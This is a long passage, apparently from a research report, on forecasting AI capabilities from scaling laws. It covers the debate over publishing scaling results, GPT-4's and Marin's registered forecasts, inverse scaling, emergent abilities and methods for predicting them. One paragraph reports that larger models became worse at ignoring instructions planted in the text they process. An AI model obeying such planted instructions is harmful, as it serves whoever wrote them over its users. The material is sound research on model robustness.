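A commenter from the research group AI Impacts offered some preliminary evidence against the half-day figure. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to affect the proportional rate of later progress.

Conjecture's researchers replied that closing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner. They argued that this moves progress up an exponential curve, so a small advance now has large effects later. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed. He pointed out that if capabilities double every year, a single 10% improvement brings every later milestone forward by log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, whether it happens early or late. The Conjecture researchers responded that an extra $2 billion of investment, growing at 20% a year, becomes far more after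 ten years. It becomes about $12.4 billion, but if the rest of the field grows at the same rate, the lead in time is unchanged.

Another commenter suggested that the authors might be right if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that it speeds up so much that capabilities would become infinite at a finite date. In the simplest version, a 10% improvement divides the remaining time by 1.1, which brings that date forward by about 11 months when ten years remain but only about two months when two years remain. Progress might follow such a curve if AI did more and more of the research on AI, a feedback loop that Anthropic described in 2023. Nobody in the exchange showed which curve was correct.

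They also disagreed about the history of chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Players of AI Dungeon, a game that used GPT-3, knew about the method long before most researchers did, and Conjecture's team believed that this delay had drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the method spread once models were good enough to benefit from it. By his account, several people had discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it even earlier. If he is right, keeping such an idea quiet would delay progress very little.

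### Competition

Information about capabilities also reaches rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled a race in which developers can gain speed by neglecting safety, and compared outcomes when capabilities are public with outcomes when they are private. Public information can reassure a developer who wrongly fears being behind, but it can also reveal that the race is close, which tempts everyone to take risks for a small advantage.

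The result depends on how reliably extra investment wins the race, which is called decisiveness. At low decisiveness, luck matters so much that neglecting safety isn't worth the risk of an accident, and the race is safe whether information is public or private. As decisiveness rises, private information is more dangerous at first, and public information becomes more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

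Scaling laws help rivals estimate one another's strength from their compute, which should reduce the risk in an uncertain race. But they also make the race less uncertain, because developers can better predict what extra spending will achieve. Scaling laws could therefore help create the more decisive races in which openness is dangerous. Emery-Xu's team did not model this second effect, and they warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

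Christiano expected published measurements to add little to competition. The people most eager to scale AI were already short of computing power and trained researchers, so exciting more people would have a limited effect.

### Public warning

Governments are unlikely to prepare for abilities they don't know about. Christiano thought information about capabilities would influence policy more than it would influence investment, because policy depends more on clear evidence and broad agreement. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, notes that 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A commitment that takes effect when a model reaches a certain capability level can work only if someone can measure that level accurately.

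A forecast could give an earlier warning than a test of a finished model. But to be useful, it would have to predict dangerous abilities, because a predicted loss of 1.9 would mean nothing to most legislators. Warnings can also backfire. A commenter on Conjecture's post argued that greater awareness of AI risk had led some people to advance capabilities faster.

### What hindsight can settle

Scaling forecasts helped justify GPT-3, so they did change developers' plans. The proposal's critic therefore underestimated their influence, but was right to expect developers to use them.

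The critic also expected someone to study the scaling of reinforcement learning soon. The first clear study of this for language models appeared only in 2025, and in Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a researcher at the research institute Ai2 describes how important his team considered it. The study concerned compute rather than task complexity, so it did not answer the proposal's original question. By then, developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without a clear public scaling law, though they may have had private ones.

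Part of Christiano's case was that language-model agents were unusually safe because they worked through steps that people could understand. He expected training them on whole tasks to make at most a marginal difference. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that developers would do more of this training, using reinforcement learning. They did, and it made a large difference. Christiano was right, however, that models would benefit more and more from written reasoning and tools, and his case for publishing measurements doesn't depend on how developers build agents.

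Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its scaling laws secret. GPT-3 might have arrived years later, or another company might have found the same laws within months. Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, so the idea was already available, but that doesn't show how soon anyone would have spent millions of dollars on it.

It is equally hard to know whether people would have used the extra time well. Christiano thought faster progress had probably been beneficial until around GPT-3, and that the world would have been safer if GPT-3 had existed in 2010. Conjecture's team put the turning point at about GPT-2, and thought the field might have developed very differently without these models. The spread of large models after GPT-3 is consistent with both views.

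### What developers publish and who can check it

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress. The 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which concerns safety measures rather than scaling laws, requires public Risk Reports on a model's capabilities, the threats it might pose and the safeguards against them. According to the policy, Anthropic removes some sensitive details about its training methods from these reports. It also aims to have independent experts review the reports.

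OpenAI published losses by date in November 2026, but to check a scaling forecast, an outsider also needs the compute and results of the smaller runs, the fitted formula, and proof of when the developer made the prediction.

Usually, only a developer's own staff can check all of this for a leading model. External reviewers can check what the developer shows them. Other researchers can test published formulas on models they can afford to train or on openly released models. They can also check the fit itself if the developer publishes its individual runs, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for DeepMind's formula. When a developer publishes only the final result and reports that it matched a forecast, outsiders can't check that claim.

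## Predicting GPT-4 before it was trained

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, describes two forecasts based on much smaller models. One was of GPT-4's loss on computer code, and the other was of how often it would solve programming problems. The second was more unusual, because the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 had predicted only loss.

OpenAI developed training methods that behaved consistently from small models to large ones, so that it could avoid tuning settings at full size. The forecasts were partly a check on this work. If GPT-4's loss had been well above the predicted value, its developers would have known that something had probably gone wrong in training.

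### The loss forecast

OpenAI measured loss on a large sample of its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It chose loss because other measures tended to be noisier across different amounts of compute. It then fitted the familiar power law with a negative exponent, b, and an irreducible loss, c:

loss = a × compute^b + c

The largest models in the fit used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. DeepMind's extrapolation for Chinchilla was far shorter, to about 190 times the compute of the largest models in its fit.

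OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. It describes the prediction as highly accurate, and GPT-4 falls on the fitted curve in its graph. But it didn't give numbers for the predicted loss, the measured loss, or a, b and c. Without c, nobody outside the company can calculate the error as a share of the reducible loss.

### Why OpenAI fitted the logarithm of the pass rate

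The second forecast used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems in the language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass a set of automatic tests. OpenAI did not fit a curve to the pass rate itself. It took the negative natural logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these values over a group of problems, and fitted:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × compute^(−k)

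An invented problem shows the advantage of doing this.

| Compute | Pass rate | −log(pass rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 8 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4 |
| 100 | 13.5% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 60.7% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 77.9% | 0.25 |

Suppose a researcher has only the first three rows and wants to predict the last, which has 1,000 times as much compute as the third. The pass rate barely moves at first, then climbs quickly, then slows down. Continuing its most recent gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute gives a forecast of 49%, which is far too low. The last column halves with each tenfold increase, and three more halvings give 0.25, which corresponds to the correct pass rate of 78%.

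*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) explains why real models might behave like this. To write a correct program, a model has to produce a series of correct tokens, and the probability of the series is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the model's total loss on that program. If the loss on every token falls towards zero as a power law with the same exponent, so does the total loss.

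The derivation makes strong assumptions. It treats one program as the only likely correct answer, although most problems have many, and it assumes that a capable enough model would never fail. Still, the same form has worked elsewhere. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

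A forecast of the average logarithm does not determine the benchmark score, because models with the same average logarithm can have different average pass rates. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an average pass rate of 50%, while a model that passes both 30% of the time has an average of 30%, but the average negative logarithm is 1.20 for both models. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, which was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

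Logarithms also cause trouble when a model never solves a problem, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This can make weak models look better than they are. For example, a model with a true pass rate of 0.03% succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. If it gets only 1,000 attempts, it will usually fail them all, and the problem will be excluded. If it does succeed, its measured pass rate will be at least 0.1%, about three times the true rate. OpenAI did not give the number of attempts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

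### Where the HumanEval forecast missed

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, so GPT-4's results did not affect the grouping. OpenAI based the forecast on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The published graph covers only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

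The forecast's failure on the easiest problems is odd, because small models supply the most data there. OpenAI did not explain the miss, but the formula may be the cause. Unlike the formula for loss, it has no floor, so it implies that the pass rate will approach 100%. Suppose it predicts 0.02 for an easy group, or a pass rate of 98%, but ambiguous instructions cause a few failures that scale can't remove, which adds 0.05. The true value is then 0.07, more than three times the prediction, and the pass rate is 93%. In a harder group with a predicted value of 1, adding 0.05 would raise it by only 5%.

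The 15 problems that OpenAI left out matter more for safety. The method works only if small models sometimes succeed, so it can't predict an ability that they never show.

### What OpenAI fixed in advance and what outsiders can check

OpenAI says it registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training started. It didn't publish that record, so readers have to trust its account of the timing. They also don't know when OpenAI decided which group of problems to show on the graph. If it chose after seeing the results for all six groups, the graph may make the method look more accurate than it is.

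The choice of benchmarks raises the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on dozens of exams and benchmarks, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored around the top 10% of human candidates. OpenAI published no forecasts for these. It claimed only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and outsiders can't tell whether it tried to predict others and failed.

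Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the work either. The company withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. If one accepts OpenAI's account, the forecasts are good evidence that it could predict these two quantities, but other developers could learn little from them about how to do the same.

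OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs began, and hoped that others would too.

### Public forecasts from Marin

The most thorough public attempt to do this comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open and is now part of the nonprofit Open Athena. In 2026 it released Delphi, a series of models trained with one recipe. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the models, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss using runs with 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the measured loss. Marin also forecast scores on HumanEval and two other benchmarks, by a less direct method.

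The team then moved to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that one with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, finished within 1% of the loss the team had registered beforehand. The team trained its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters with 23 billion active, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute.

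Before the large run, the team trained four smaller models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the large run's compute in total, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text. In September, Hall wrote that the run was in line with the team's predictions.

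| Forecast | Extrapolation factor in compute | Evidence that it came first | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code | About 10,000 | OpenAI's statement | Highly accurate, but no figures |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | About 1,000 | OpenAI's statement | Accurate for most groups, too high for the easiest |
| Delphi, loss | About 300 | Registered forecast | Within 0.2% |
| Marin 535B, Paloma | About 300 | Public forecast during training | On track in September |

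The Paloma forecast is harder to judge than the one for Delphi. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team intended to improve the model as it trained. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the model finished pretraining on 5 November and that the team changed the data mixture along the way. A score worse than the forecast would clearly count against it, but a better score could mean either that the changes helped or that the original formula was too pessimistic.

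Marin's record also shows how much accurate forecasts depend on stable training. The team had started an earlier 32-billion-parameter model with largely untested settings, and its loss repeatedly spiked. In small trials before the 535-billion-parameter run, the team found similar risks. In one trial, raising a single learning rate by 20% increased the largest spikes in the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the parameters, from about 6 times their typical size to about 60 times.

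Dial's team also avoided designs that differed much from its previous models unless they offered a large advantage, because its earlier evidence of stability would have been less relevant to a new design. OpenAI had likewise built its methods to be predictable. These successes show that developers can make a training run predictable if they design it for that purpose, but not that every large run is predictable.

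Other developers have used small models without publicly forecasting the results of a particular run. *Predictable Scale* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, used about 1,000 small models to judge how well a training strategy would scale. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, the formula it fitted includes a term for the interaction between model size and data. The AI company Magic used scaling laws to compare costs in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained its model for about $4 million and estimated that an equally capable model would otherwise cost more than $100 million.

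### Tasks on which larger models did worse

OpenAI's formula for pass rates can only predict improvement, because α and k are positive. But on some tasks, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, with prizes of up to $100,000.

Each entrant submitted at least 300 examples of a task, along with results for GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers then tested the entries on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. People checked a sample of examples from each winning task and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

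Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes, all of them third prizes. None won a higher prize, mainly because the entrants had not shown that failures on these tasks would have serious consequences in the real world. McKenzie and colleagues suggested four causes of inverse scaling:

| Suggested cause | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| The model prefers memorised text to its instructions | End the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" |
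| It imitates mistakes people make | Decide whether John has no pet, if having a pet would mean having a dog and he has no dog |
| It does an easier task instead | Choose what a beagle is *not*: a dog or a pigeon |
| The examples in its prompt are misleading | Judge whether a bet was wise |

OpenAI used the last of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, for GPT-4. The prompt gives ten example bets, each labeled as a good or bad decision. In all ten, the good bets happened to win and the bad bets lost. The final question breaks this pattern. In one case, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet was still bad, since its expected value was −$46.70, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will label it a good decision.

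Small models scored at chance. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, many models scored below chance, apparently because they had become good enough to detect the misleading pattern. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

OpenAI presented this reversal as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. McKenzie and colleagues also questioned whether GPT-4 belonged on the same curve as the earlier models, and did not know whether the tested version had received further training from human feedback. The reversal may therefore be due to something other than scale.

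Hindsight Neglect was also a favourable choice. McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4's results on five other winning tasks. GPT-4 did well on three and had mixed results on one. On Memo Trap, the task with altered sayings, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

### Declines that turn upward

Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google had already seen some declines reverse in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). They tested four sizes of PaLM, Google's language model, on the 11 winning tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, performance on six tasks fell and then rose again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Performance still got worse on four tasks and improved throughout on one.

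Wei and colleagues suggested that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Suppose each question has two possible answers. A model does the intended task on a share t of the questions, does the distractor on a share d, and guesses on the rest. Then:

accuracy = 50% + (t − d)/2

A small model can do neither task, so it scores 50%. A medium-sized model that does the distractor on 80% of questions and never does the intended task scores 10%. A large model that does the intended task on 80% of questions and the distractor on 10% scores 85%. A forecaster who has tested only the small and medium-sized models has seen d rise but knows nothing about t, so no curve fitted to their scores could reliably predict the recovery.

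The Google team did not test this explanation directly, and with only four sizes of PaLM, each upturn depends on very few models. A U-shaped curve also doesn't mean that the largest model is good at the task, since on several tasks it still did no better than the smallest.

Some trends reverse from improvement to decline. One winning task asked models to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions inside them. Models improved until about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse, because they had become better at following instructions, including those they were supposed to ignore. A developer who stopped measuring at 10²¹ FLOP would have expected larger models to be safer against attacks that place instructions in the text.

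The direction of a trend can also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the trends on the four tasks where larger models had still been doing worse became U-shaped or flat. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, extra examples also improved the trends on most tasks, but they made every model worse at rounding to a given number of significant figures.

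## Abilities that appear suddenly

On some tasks, small models all score at chance or zero, and only a much larger model does well. Forecasters therefore have no trend to extrapolate from the small models' scores. Ganguli and colleagues drew attention to this problem in February 2022, when they described large models as having predictable loss but unpredictable abilities.

Three-digit addition is one example. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On MMLU, all versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, little better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

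Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0 as it learns to add, its average loss falls by only 0.000005. Random variation between training runs, which Kaplan and colleagues put at about 0.02, is 4,000 times larger, so the change wouldn't be visible on a loss curve.

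People can also type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone asks for it. Forecasters can't plot scores for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### The definition and the first examples

Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its standard definition. Under this definition, an ability counts as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. They also listed the scale at which each ability first appeared:

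| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems by chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
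| Answering MMLU's exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA was a Google model built for conversation. Its two rows list the scale at which writing out the steps began to help, and the other rows list the scale at which scores rose clearly above chance.

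The Word in Context benchmark shows how flat scores can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design might be at fault because it read text in only one direction. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, which had the same basic design but was trained with about eight times as much compute.

The scales in the table depend on the model as well as the ability. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model scored near chance, but a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better, perhaps because of better training data. Abilities may also appear less suddenly than they seem to. GPT-3's two largest versions differ 13-fold in size, with none in between, so its skill at addition could have grown gradually across that gap.

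### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument runs:

1. A model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows.
2. The probability p that it gets a token right therefore rises smoothly.
3. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the model succeeds with a probability of about p^L.
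4. For long answers, p^L stays near zero over a wide range of p and then climbs steeply.

Here is the calculation for an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

When an answer is ten tokens long, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes an average of three mistakes but raises the share of perfect answers by only 11 percentage points. Going from 90% to 95% removes half a mistake but raises that share by 25 points. A researcher who counts only perfect answers will miss most of the early progress. This compounding is also why OpenAI fitted the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate.

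The formula treats mistakes on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this is false, since in a sum, for example, one wrong carry can make the next digit wrong too.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. A model gets the point if it gives the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. If the right option's probability rises from 20% to 29% while a wrong option stays at 30%, the score does not change.

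Small tests can also miss low success rates. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will score zero on such a test about nine times out of ten and appear unable to do the task at all.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, they saw the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. The jump became a steady improvement when they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

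They also generated more questions to measure accuracy more precisely. Even the smallest model then gave fully correct answers more often than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. However, the evidence that accuracy improves smoothly with model size is limited, because the largest model was 26 times the size of the second largest.

For BIG-bench, the team mostly had to rely on published scores. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules showed signs of emergence. More than 92% of the abilities in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities appeared under just two rules. One gave credit for choosing the right option, and the other for matching the right answer exactly. The 92% figure would be less striking if most BIG-bench tasks used those two rules.

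The team could examine LaMDA's answers more closely because BIG-bench had released them. It took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

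Finally, the team deliberately created jumps in image models, where it knew of no earlier reports of them. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The team produced a similar effect with LeNet, the Bell Labs digit reader, by giving credit only when a network read several digits in a row correctly.

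The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the jumps in language models. The paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it doesn't deny that language models could have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

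### Why a smoother score may not settle the matter

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Sometimes only complete success is useful. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that the measure policymakers care about most may also be all-or-nothing. For instance, a government worried about AI-written malware needs to know when the malware will work.

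A smoother score helps a forecaster only if they choose it before the jump and can convert it into the score that matters. Knowing beforehand which smooth curve to trust is much harder than finding one after a large model has succeeded. For a ten-digit sum, a reasonable conversion is p^L, the accuracy per digit raised to the number of digits. No such simple formula exists for a legal argument or a large program, which can be right in many different ways.

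Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged the mirage argument more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. They also did 28 smaller training runs on up to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same data, tokenizer and basic design. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size.

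On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. The four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The 28 smaller runs all stayed close to chance on these four, so a forecaster with only those runs' scores would have seen no sign of the later improvement.

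Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the right option, a continuous measure, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this wasn't real progress. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it knows just as little about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the models did not score below that until they reached the threshold.

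Du's team believes the same problem affects the LaMDA results. The team estimates that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance, but this estimate depends on a guess about how Schaeffer's team scaled the scores.

These findings are good evidence against the claim that scoring rules explain everything, though the team did not try continuous scores on the maths problems. They do not show sudden jumps either, because scores rose gradually after the threshold. These abilities are hard to predict because scores stay flat until the threshold. Once the threshold is known, a scaling law for loss can estimate how large a model must be to cross it, but Du and colleagues could locate the threshold only by training models that crossed it. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their tokenizer and mixture of text.

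Another objection is that the models may not have gained new abilities at all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that a study by Lu and colleagues attributed the supposed abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). This may explain better what the models are doing, but a forecaster would still have to predict when that combination becomes good enough for a given task.

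### Detecting very low success rates

One remedy is to keep the all-or-nothing score and measure it much more precisely. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* does this with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a problem again and again until it has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice, or has made about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is:

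success rate ≈ successes / attempts

If the second success comes on attempt 5,000, the estimated success rate is 0.04%. An ordinary test would probably have recorded no successes. But when successes are rare, stopping at the second one gives an estimate that is, on average, about twice the true rate.

The team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the results of the largest. It tried fitting one curve to the whole test and fitting a separate curve to each problem. For the separate curves, the team also used the loss on correct answers where successes were too rare.

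| Task | Measured success rate | Prediction from one curve | Prediction from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline result, in the first row, is that separate curves gave an error of 0.05% of the measured value. On Emoji Movie, in which a model must name a film from a few emoji, their error was 19%. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. Still, researchers had cited Emoji Movie as an example of emergence, and the small models were already improving at it.

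The method does not work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. It also takes a lot of computation. A model that never succeeds has to make all 100,000 attempts, and the forecaster still learns only that its success rate is very low.

### Tracking the wrong options

Multiple-choice tests need a different remedy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues used five model families and a dozen benchmarks to trace, step by step, how a score is calculated and find where it stops being predictable.

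The calculation starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct option, out of everything it could write next, then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options. The model's answer is the option with the largest share of that total.

At each step, the team measured how closely the result for each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the start, but for only about 40% after the division. Converting the shares into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

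The division makes the score harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and the three wrong ones 20% each answers correctly. If it instead gives one wrong option 60% and the other two nothing, it answers incorrectly, although the right option still has 40%. So even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability may not predict the score.

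Larger models often give more probability to both right and wrong options, perhaps because they are better at recognising what a plausible answer looks like. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Right option | Most likely wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 2% | Wrong |
| Medium | 10% | 15% | Wrong |
| Large | 45% | 30% | Right |

The right option's probability rises 45-fold across the three models, but the medium model still gives a wrong answer a higher probability. A forecaster needs both columns to predict when the right option will overtake the wrong one.

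Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, so Schaeffer's earlier advice to use continuous scores has limits. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because the average probability of the wrong options is a poor guide to whether any one of them will be more probable than the right option. The team suggests fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, but did not show that this works. For a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

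### Revealing an ability early by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to predict an ability while models still performed at chance. They used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to do better than chance at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, so weaker models can show the ability. With more fine-tuning examples, this happens at an even higher loss.

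Snell's team describes the score with a flat line that turns upwards at a loss of E:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

Here B is the score before the turn and A is the slope after it. To predict E for a model that has not been fine-tuned, they:

1. Fine-tune several weak models on different numbers of examples.
2. Fit a curve showing how E changes with the number of examples.
3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt.

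They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of openly available models. They fitted only to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 of the true loss.

That margin is fairly generous. The team calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 for Meta's LLaMA 2 models would take more than four times as many parameters.

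The team also left out the later saved versions to measure how far ahead it could predict. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models that had used about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. On the other two benchmarks, it worked with models that had used about half. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 covered a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but its small models could already solve some of the problems.

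All of these tests used models that already existed. The LLaMA 2 exercise produced a real forecast, about a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this on.

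Fine-tuning needs examples, so a developer can use it to look for a suspected danger but not for one nobody has imagined. Snell's team also doesn't know why it works. Fine-tuning might bring out something the model has already learned, or it might speed up a change that pretraining would have caused later.

### Can anyone foresee a break in the trend?

A different response is to accept that trends change and put the change into the formula. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly together. With one break, it is:

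error = a + b × scale^(−c) × (1 + (scale/d)^(1/f))^(−g × f)

The break is at scale d. Well below d, the last bracket is close to 1, so the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent −c and a floor of a. Well above d, the exponent becomes −(c + g). The constant f sets how gradual the change is.

The paper reports that this formula extrapolates considerably better than earlier ones and can describe sharp turns such as those in arithmetic. But the formula needs six constants for one break and three more for each further break, so four or five models are too few to determine them all.

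The value of f mainly determines whether data from before a break can reveal it. The table shows how far the error falls below the original power law when g is 0.5 and the floor is zero.

| Scale | Sharp break (f = 0.5) | Gradual break (f = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of d | 0.25% | 24% |
| Ten times d | 68% | 76% |

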